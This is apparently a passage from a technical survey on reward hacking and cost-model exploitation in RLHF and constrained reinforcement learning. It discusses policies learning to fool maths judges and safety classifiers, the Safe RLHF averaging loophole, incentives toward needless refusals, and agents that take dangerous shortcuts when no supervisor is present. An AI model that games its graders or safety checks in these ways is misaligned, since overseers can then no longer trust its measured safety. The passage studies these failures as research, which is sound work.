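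*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the selection strength at which true reward peaks. Like β in cPes, this strength depends on the particular pair of models, so a new reward model would require retuning.

### Training a policy against a classifier

The results on safety hacking apply to N independent answers from a fixed model. Some systems instead revise an answer in response to its score, or search for a good answer step by step. Wachi and colleagues expect that such adaptive search may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but their theory and experiments do not cover it. Training also changes the model, making high-scoring answers more likely with each update. A trained policy can therefore produce violations that the filter misses and that the original model would almost never have produced.

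Early measurements concerned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimized language models against the smaller ones, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. The large model's score followed

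d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results. Penalizing the KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also show that simple noise can't explain the fall in true reward. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, choosing answers with a higher measured reward always raises the expected true reward, though by less than it raises the measured reward. A fall requires errors with a different distribution, or errors related to the true reward, as in the toy problem, where the unsafe answers had the noisiest scores.

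In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much optimization is safe for a given amount of data. With M human comparisons and a KL divergence limit of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. The KL divergence for best-of-N is about log N − 1, so N should grow roughly in proportion to M. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted dependence on M well. They tested only selecting and reweighting sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

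A classifier's error rate can rise considerably when a policy is trained against it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve school maths problems, with rewards based on a second language model's yes-or-no judgement of each answer. The judge did not see the correct answer and did not change during training. A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smallest policy's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training. For a judge with 7 billion parameters from the same family, the rate rose from 16% to 47%.

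Accuracy on new problems did not rise to match the judges' acceptance rates. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 25% while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. Many of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with a small mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 policy-judge pairs. A judge's average accuracy therefore gives some indication of how badly training will exploit it, but greatly understates its final error rate.

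Wang's judges assessed correctness, whereas Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained language models against safety classifiers and got more encouraging results. Their main classifier, Jev, is a commercial model that estimates the probability p that an answer is harmful. On human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently rejected a harmless one. A policy could therefore exploit Jev only by finding more harmful answers that it misses.

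On harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues used 1 − p as the reward. They then used another safety classifier to count the harmful answers that Jev rated safe with high confidence. In the main run with Llama, an open language model, such answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. The rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Yet in most comparisons these answers made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

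The form of the reward made a large difference. When Lee and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the rate of confident missed violations rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Under this rule, an answer with p = 0.49 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe one, so the reward does not push the policy to improve it. Training compared eight answers to each prompt and updated the policy based only on differences in their rewards. With the 0-or-1 reward, all eight scored the same for 92% of harmful prompts, and the remaining differences were large. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, since the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 29% to about 16%.

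These runs lack one condition for cost exploitation, because the policy gained nothing when an unsafe answer was more useful. On harmful prompts, its reward came only from the safety classifier, and the variants that also rewarded helpfulness did so only on other prompts. A product that rewards helpful answers to every prompt and uses the classifier as a constraint would give the policy an incentive to produce useful but unsafe answers, so the fall in missed violations may not carry over to it.

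The measurements are also uncertain. Two people checked a sample of late-training answers from runs that used 1 − p as the reward. Among answers that Jev confidently passed and the other classifier flagged as harmful or controversial, they judged only 13.3% harmful. Nobody did the same check on the runs with a 0-or-1 reward, although a second reference model also showed an increase there.

Adding another classifier may help less than its accuracy suggests, because classifiers share blind spots. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about 3. In the sample from late in training, two people found 10 harmful answers between them among those that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of these, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The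 two people often disagreed, and did not agree that any of the 10 was harmful, so some of the shared blind spot may be answers whose harm is hard for anyone to judge.

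## Harmfulness cost models in language model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model an incentive to exploit a learned safety score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Safe RLHF* adds a cost model for harmfulness and treats the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with a Lagrange multiplier balancing helpfulness against harm. Later researchers have pointed to three weaknesses in this design that a language model could exploit.

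### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In ordinary RLHF, labellers give a single preference, so each must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had labellers rank responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

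*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the labelling scheme. Labellers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and financial crime, and marked the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness, with every safe answer ranked above every harmful one for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels, 361,903 helpfulness comparisons and 361,903 harmlessness comparisons. Labellers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

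### The cost model and the policy update

The cost model C gives each answer a number, which should be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. For a pair in which labellers ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, training minimizes

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison term shrinks as the score of y₁ rises above that of y₂. The two sign terms shrink as each score moves to its proper side of zero. Comparisons alone would fix only the differences between scores, since adding 100 to all of them would change nothing. The sign terms supply the zero point that a constraint needs.

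Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost over all prompts and answers instead. Du, Kong and Srikant also call the original version hard to solve with neural networks and, like many others, use the average in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025).

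The policy update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. It favours answers with a high value of

(A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the updates steady as λ shifts the balance between reward and cost. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 3, cost has three-quarters of the weight. Training adjusts λ using a moving average of the cost model's scores. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

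### Three rounds of training in 2023

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of the method on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each round they collected new answers and labels, retrained the reward and cost models, then trained the policy. From the second round on, they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the current model. They limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

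Human labellers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons, also judged by people, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

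This is strong evidence that the method reduced the harms the labellers were looking for. But the judges used the same idea of harm as the training data labellers, so both could miss a kind of harm outside the 14 categories. The cost models classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85% in later rounds, which left many errors that a policy could exploit.

### Sensitivity to alarming words

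Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the Safe RLHF cost model responds to keywords more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a basic lock. The reply is that picking a lock isn't realistic without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this harmless reply a score of 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to help extract government data and called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

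A policy could exploit such a weakness by describing a harmful procedure in everyday words, which would lower the measured cost without reducing the harm. It could also avoid penalties on harmless answers by leaving out any word that sounds dangerous, but this would make the answers vaguer.

The wider evidence for keyword sensitivity is hard to interpret. Pandit and colleagues report that, on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model correctly rejected all 534 harmful answers but also rejected 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the figures that Dai and colleagues reported. A misplaced threshold would produce this pattern regardless of the words in the answers.

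The other test used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. The cost model handled only 7% of cases correctly in each group. Because the model rejects nearly everything, this result is little evidence about the effect of keywords in particular. A cleaner test would score the same answer twice, once with the alarming word and once with a neutral substitute.

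### Rankings that move the threshold

The second criticism concerns the loss function. If labellers rank two safe answers, the comparison term raises the score of the one they consider worse, and Pandit and colleagues argue that this can push it above zero. In their counterexample, a very safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9 and labellers consistently rank another safe answer, with score c, as more harmful. Five answers make ten pairs, so the comparison gets a weight of 10 and the safety label a weight of 5:

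−10 log σ(c + 0.9) − 5 log σ(−c).

The loss is lowest where the two pressures on c balance, which requires 10(1 − σ(c + 0.9)) = 5σ(c). At c = 0, the left side is 2.9 and the right side is 2.5, so increasing c still reduces the loss. The two sides are equal at c ≈ 0.12. The cost model therefore classifies an answer labelled safe as unsafe, and the policy has an incentive to replace it with something closer to the −0.9 answer, such as a bare refusal.

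The same weights can also produce a missed violation. Suppose one harmful answer scores +0.9 and labellers consistently rank a second harmful answer as milder. The second answer then ends up with a score of −0.12, so a policy could give mildly harmful answers without penalty.

However, the counterexample weights the terms differently from the published loss. Dai and colleagues' formula adds both sign terms for each pair, so an answer that appears in four pairs has its safety label counted four times. With equal weights for comparisons and labels, the minimum is at c = −0.45, on the correct side of zero.

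This holds for any number of answers if the labels are consistent and the network can set each score freely. Suppose the highest-scoring safe answer had a score above zero. In each pair with another safe answer, the comparison term would push its score up with a slope of at most ½, while the sign term would pull it down with a slope of more than ½. Comparisons with harmful answers would pull it down further, so the score would fall until it was no longer positive.

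Comparisons may still shift the threshold in practice, because real networks give similar scores to similar answers and labellers often disagree about rankings. But the effect is not built into the loss in the way Pandit and colleagues claim.

### Averaging harm over prompts

The third weakness is that the limit applies to the average score, which would be a problem even if every score were right. Suppose the policy's answers score −5 on 90% of prompts and +40 on the other 10%. The average is −4.5 + 4 = −0.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0 while giving very harmful answers to one prompt in ten.

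Limiting the average cost is a bigger problem here than with a robot's collisions, because negative scores on safe answers can offset positive scores on harmful ones. With costs of 0 or 1, a limit of 0.02 would allow at most 2% of answers to be harmful. Signed scores give no such bound. If harmful answers score +1 and safe ones −5, a policy can meet a limit of 0 with 83% of its answers harmful. A limit of −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, would still allow a third of its answers to be harmful.

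Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and observed it in training. They trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, five times each, and counted the answers in each batch of 128 that the cost model scored as unsafe (a positive cost). Near the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers were still unsafe. On prompts where the starting model's average cost already met the limit, nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training with Safe RLHF did not make it safer.

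A policy can exploit a limit on average cost by giving very safe answers where doing so loses little reward and harmful answers where they earn the most. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be safe, so a policy that earns extra reward this way is exploiting a limit that applies to the average instead of to each answer. HC-RLHF, the variant with a held-out safety test, has the same weakness because its test also checks average cost.

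### How false alarms and missed violations affect the policy

False alarms push the policy towards refusals and bland wording. Suppose a good answer about locks earns a reward of 5 but wrongly gets a cost of 0.8. A vague answer earns 3 at a cost of −2, and a refusal earns 1 at a cost of −4. With λ = 2, reward minus λ times cost is 3.4 for the good answer, 7 for the vague one and 9 for the refusal.

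Even if the false alarm in this example were corrected and the good answer scored −0.5, its value would rise only to 6, still below the refusal's. The Lagrangian method rewards answers for being safer than necessary, so while λ is high it can favour refusal even when the cost model classifies every answer correctly.

A needless refusal isn't cost exploitation in itself, because it doesn't break the intended constraint on harm. But it makes the model less useful, and its low cost can offset the cost of harmful answers to other prompts. False alarms also raise the average cost, which raises λ and strengthens the preference for refusals.

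Raising the multiplier λ reduces only the harm that the cost model detects. If the model gives a harmful answer a negative cost, a higher λ makes that answer more attractive. For example, an answer with a reward of 6 and a learned cost of −1 has a value of 8 at λ = 2 and 10 at λ = 4.

Some evidence suggests that training with a cost model can make language models too cautious. When Pandit and colleagues trained with a fixed penalty weight of 30, every answer passed their cost model, but many safe answers became much less helpful. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks for a baseball player's home address. The Safe RLHF model's response was a one-sentence refusal. The response from a model trained with Peng and colleagues' method was more than 100 words long and included thanks to the user and a disclaimer about machine-generated text. The padding could come from the reward model,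 since helpfulness scores may favour long answers.

Models trained with Safe RLHF did not generally default to refusing requests, though. Human judges in the original study found them much more helpful than Alpaca, although Peng and colleagues measured a small fall in the learned helpfulness score.

### Penalizing each unsafe answer

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) so that a safe answer cannot offset a harmful one. In the lock example, the refusal is then worth 1 and the vague answer 3 at any λ, so training favors the vague answer over the refusal. The penalty weight can only rise during training, up to a cap.

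The table shows the share of answers that each of two judges considered safe. The cost model, which had also supplied the training signal, judged answers to prompts from the Safe RLHF test set. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, judged answers to 100 prompts from that set and to a wider collection of about 500 that included those 100.

| Model | Cost model | GPT-4o, same prompt set | GPT-4o, wider collection |
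|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 48% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 81% | 51.2% |
| with RePO | 96.1% | 94% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 37% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 73% | 45.9% |
| with RePO | 91.5% | 86% | 68.6% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF according to both judges, so its advantage is not just an artefact of the training cost model. Most of the gap between the first and last columns comes from the harder prompts in the wider collection rather than from gaming. The untrained models also did much worse on that collection.

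On the same prompt set, GPT-4o rated 4 percentage points more of Alpaca's answers safe than the cost model did before training, but 10 points fewer after Safe RLHF. A policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would produce such a reversal. For Llama, the difference was 4 to 5 points both before and after training. GPT-4o's ratings cover only 100 prompts, so this is at most weak evidence of exploitation.

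Peng and colleagues chose the scale of the reward and cost signals partly to keep the policy from gaming the models with meaningless text that could score well on both. They do not report how often this happened.

RePO relies on the cost model to identify unsafe answers. It can stop safe answers from compensating for violations the model detects, but it still does not penalize those the model misses.

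### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues' method, CS-RLHF, uses a cost model that learns only from safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability of harm. They trained it on 2,500 examples, including harmless answers that contain alarming words. When they instead trained it on the Safe RLHF data, it flagged 22 of 466 safe answers as harmful and missed 8 of 534 harmful ones.

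The second change replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, so that training maximizes

J_R − λ·max(J_C − d, 0).

If rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. A policy that exceeded it by more would lose more than R to the penalty and score below zero, while any policy within the limit scores at least zero. This guarantee applies only to the average learned cost, so it doesn't cover violations the cost model misses or individual answers. Because cost scores can't be negative, low-scoring answers can offset high-scoring ones only to a limited extent. With d = 0.1, for example, it takes nine answers that score 0 to offset each one that scores 1.

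Human evaluators compared the two changes separately and together:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training examples, which probably favoured that model. The comparison can't show that absolute labels caused the improvement, because the new cost model also differed in its training data and base model. Dai and colleagues had tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did.

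The results here also depended on the judge. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, the CS-RLHF cost model rated 106 answers from the CS-RLHF policy as safe, compared with 22 from the Safe RLHF policy. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, CS-RLHF won 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. The two evaluations used different prompts and questions, so these figures don't measure how much the cost model exaggerated the improvement, but the human result is a much more reliable guide to its size.

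Another of their experiments nearly tests for gaming directly. The CS-RLHF cost model screened 1,000 answers from each policy, and human experts checked the ones it accepted. They found 56 of 898 (6.2%) unsafe for the policy trained against this cost model, and 72 of 786 (9.2%) for the Safe RLHF policy. If training had taught the CS-RLHF policy to exploit the cost model by producing unsafe answers that it misses, we would expect that policy to have the higher rate. But the CS-RLHF policy was also safer overall, which could hide a modest amount of exploitation. A better test would track the number of missed violations throughout training, as Lee and colleagues did with Jev.

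### Underestimated averages in preference-based constraints

A learned cost can rank every case correctly and still give the wrong average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that this happens when a few cases are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle often hits several more. Comparisons show only that such a run is worse, and the cost model tends to underestimate how much worse.

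The paper's method, PbCRL, changes the sign term for unsafe cases from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), which pushes their scores further above zero. The difference was clear in robot navigation, where the true costs were known. The table compares PbCRL with the type of cost-model loss used in Safe RLHF.

| Task | True limit | Cost with Safe RLHF's loss | Cost with PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
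| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the original loss, the robots satisfied the learned constraint but violated the true one on all three tasks. This is the clearest evidence of the problem among these studies, because it doesn't depend on a human or a language model recognizing harm. The comparisons and safety labels were simulated from the true costs, so labelling errors cannot explain the result. PbCRL reduced reward by 3% to 4% on two tasks and by 22% on Push. Setting δ too high made the robots overcautious. Some of the improvement on Goal also came from updating the cost model during training. Without those updates, the true cost was 22.7.

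The evidence for language models is much weaker. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.2 1B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with those of an unnamed opponent. PbCRL won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 76.5%, but PPO trained on reward alone won 60.7%. The reward-only model had an average learned cost of −0.57, so it met a limit of 0 without any constraint. PbCRL and Safe RLHF had almost the same average cost, −3.03 and −2.97, so the cause of the 5.6-point difference is unclear.

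### The scale of the experiments

All these language models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the main experiments used exchanges of one question and one answer. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work. A harmful request spread over several turns would be a harder test, because each answer might look safe on its own.

Results at this scale do not show whether larger models would exploit their cost models more. A more capable policy can phrase a harmful answer in more ways and may find errors that a 7-billion-parameter model misses. But a larger cost model may make fewer errors, as the larger judges did in Wang's experiments with maths problems. The amount of exploitation probably depends on whether the policy or the cost model improves faster, and none of these studies varied the two independently.

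## Harms the cost function does not measure

A robot's cost function often measures only one or two specific harms, such as collisions, whereas cost models for language models cover a broad idea of harm, even if they misjudge some answers. Limiting the measured harms can lead the robot to cause a different harm that its cost function leaves out.

### A collision limit that damages gardens

Suppose the delivery robot now works on a residential street and can take three routes.

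| Route | Reward | Collisions | Garden damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The cost function counts only collisions. Without a constraint, the robot takes the fast route and never touches a garden. If the designers limit it to 1 collision, the best single route is the shortcut, which does 6 units of damage. The slow route harms nothing, but the robot has no reason to take it. If the robot can mix routes, its best mix is the fast route 25% of the time and the shortcut 75% of the time, which averages a reward of 9.25, exactly 1 collision and 4.5 units of damage.

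The constraint causes the garden damage, and tightening it makes the damage worse, just as the safety margin made the unregistered bumps along the wall worse. With a limit of 0, the robot always takes the shortcut, and the damage rises from 4.5 to 6.

As in the earlier example with three policies, the missing harm also lowers the ideal multiplier λ, which is 0.25 here and would be 1 if gardens were off limits.

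This kind of substitution is hard to anticipate. Designers who watch an unconstrained robot for mistakes will see collisions but no garden damage, so they may not think of gardens until they have imposed the collision limit.

A harm can go unmeasured for three reasons. The designers may never have written it into the cost function. They may have included it, but the robot's sensors can't detect it, as when a forward-facing camera misses the plants crushed behind the wheels. Or the harm may depend on history that the state omits. A lawn may survive one crossing a week but not five, and the robot's current position does not show how often it has crossed. Designers therefore need both to define a harm and to give the robot sensors that can detect it.

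### What happens to attributes an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In its model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and people always want more of each. The attributes compete for resources, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. Similarly, as long as λ is above zero, a constrained agent's training objective improves with more reward and fewer collisions but does not depend on what happens to gardens.

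Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

The gains could still outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives a condition under which they eventually don't. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy ends with utility no higher than u, however low u is. Without the compactness condition, the result no longer holds for every incomplete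 proxy.

Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The sum of the four values' squares can be at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at 6.8 each, utility is 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to their minimum of 0.

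The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can go below 0. Unlimited losses require an attribute that can get much worse. The theorems give a reason to expect a robot to ruin a garden if that helps with deliveries. But because the damage to a garden is limited, they don't show that the street would be better off without the robot.

NeurIPS reviewers criticized other assumptions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). One wrote that the results depend heavily on requiring utility and resource use to increase with every attribute, and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to a real reinforcement learning problem. Another objected that the model assumes an agent that can do arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build AI for specific tasks and test its objectives. This objection is weaker for language model agents, which take on many kinds of task.

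The assumption about resources matters more for constrained agents. Once all resources are in use in the model, improving one attribute always worsens another. In the street example, the robot ignores gardens but does not damage them, because damaging them gains it nothing until it has a collision limit to meet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the ignored attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. However, a reviewer pointed out that this works only if nothing besides the robot changes the world. If the proxy ignores the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back to hold its height constant.

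They also suggest that people regularly revise the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions, each step increases utility until the most important ignored attribute matters as much as those in the proxy. But the same reviewer noted that people would need to know how much each attribute matters, and they are often unaware of the attributes that matter most to them.

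### General penalties for side effects

Researchers call these unintended harms negative side effects. Some have tried to prevent them without listing each one, by penalizing actions that limit what the agent can do later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state as the highest achievable value of E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps needed to reach it. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never restore has 0. A penalty on lost reachability therefore discourages irreversible actions more than reversible ones.

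Calculating reachability for every pair of states is impractical in large environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a cheaper penalty based on an auxiliary reward that has nothing to do with the task. Let Q_aux(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The agent then trains on

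R(s, a) − w × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, do nothing)|,

where w is the weight of the penalty. An action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing, incurs a large penalty even if no designer thought of the harm.

They tested the penalty in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The reward ignored disturbances to green cells, which counted as side effects. Across four tasks, the penalty reduced side effects to 28–75% of the level for an agent trained on reward alone. On the only task in which new cells appeared at random, it reduced side effects to 39% of that level and raised reward by 11%.

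A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects on two of the three static tasks. When new cells appeared at random, though, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. As with the growing tree, the world changes whatever the agent does. The method of Turner and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing. But it also needs the right penalty weight, and at high values of w the agent stopped moving.

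The auxiliary reward in these experiments was computed from the agent's observations, so a harm that never affects those observations incurs no penalty. The penalty also measures change rather than harm, so it can discourage a large but useful change and permit a serious harm that barely affects what the agent can do. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising for some types of side effects but found that important challenges remained.

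Language model agents also cause side effects. In one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, the agent must push a box out of its way, which it can do reversibly or irreversibly. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapts this task to a database migration, where the hidden danger is irreversibly replacing the database's structure.

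*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the original gridworlds to text and tested four language models from 2025. The models saw the grid and the available actions but no description of the goal. On the box task, their average observed reward was between 32 and 42, and the hidden score, which also counts safety, was 6 to 10 points lower. Çağatan and Zhao do not consider this gap large, but it appeared in all four models. The gap was 13 to 17 points in another environment, where the observed reward penalizes a dangerous shortcut only if a supervisor is present.

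They then trained smaller models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward in the supervisor environment. The untrained models had shown no gap between observed reward and hidden score, but one appeared during training. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a longer record of past steps closed the gap in the smaller models.

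Some of the untrained models' failures occurred because the models lacked information. In a boat-racing environment, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, about half the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on the box task. Their results show that optimizing an incomplete reward can produce unmeasured harm, but because they did not impose a cost limit, the results don't show whether a constraint shifts harm from one kind to another.

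### Harms the sensors cannot show

A complete list of harms is not enough if the agent's sensors can't detect them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies safety filters that rely on a world model's predictions from camera images, and distinguishes two problems. In an estimation gap, current observations don't reveal a quantity that determines safety, such as temperature. In a prediction gap, the sensors can show a failure once it has happened but don't provide enough information to predict it.

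The simplest experiment simulates a vehicle on a hot plate. The vehicle heats up on the plate and cools down elsewhere, and it is unsafe if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the camera images, burns become visible only after the vehicle leaves the plate. A filter trained with both camera and thermal images learned to accelerate off the plate before the vehicle overheated. With camera images alone, the filter learned to stay on the plate, because leaving would have produced images of a burnt vehicle. The filter had no task reward to gain from this, so optimizing the measure of safety was enough by itself to produce cost exploitation.

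In the physical version, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The camera-only filter left the pan on the plate in 17 of 20 trials. The filter with a thermal sensor lifted it in all 20.

The camera-only filter failed even though it often intervened early, because its intervention usually left the pan where it was. When Kim and colleagues tested the two world models' predictions over 16 steps, both models missed violations in about 2% of cases, but the camera-only model raised false alarms in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. Checking only for missed violations would therefore have shown no difference between them. In one example, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure. False alarms like this probably explain why the filter left the pan in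 place, since it is unlikely to choose lifting if the model rates lifting as dangerous as waiting.

Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X is the observation, they estimate

I(Y; X)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. A value of 1 means that the observation settles whether the system is safe, and 0 means that it reveals nothing. In the vehicle simulation, the camera scored 0.18 and the thermal sensor 0.91. A classifier using only camera images was still right 86% of the time, partly because most states were safe, so its accuracy concealed most of the gap.

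The test needs correct labels, which here came from heat measurements. It can show that a sensor is inadequate for a known harm, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody has labelled.

Extra sensors may be needed only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only camera images but learned to predict the thermal images as well. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't determine how hot the pan was, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal sensor. Lifting the pan too early does no harm, so the filter had to choose the right action in this task but didn't have to time it precisely. If the safe action had depended on the temperature, thermal images in training might not have been enough.

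The prediction gap appeared when a robot tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilt rice but not what is in the bottle beforehand, whereas a touch sensor can provide evidence of its contents. Overall, the world models with and without touch seemed almost equally good, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.991 and 0.988. But when their predictions disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

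The camera-only model assigned a low spill probability to many actions that led to spills. To compensate, Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept at most about 12% of actions that led to spills. The camera-only filter then had to block any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow actions with a probability of up to 24%. The researchers ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

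| Bottle | Poured, camera only | Poured, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for full bottles, but the camera-only filter did so by blocking nearly everything, including 82% of the harmless attempts with an empty bottle. Calibration reduced spills but could not supply the missing information. The guarantee covers only the kind of failure in the calibration data and assumes that future runs resemble those recordings.

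### Harms that depend on history

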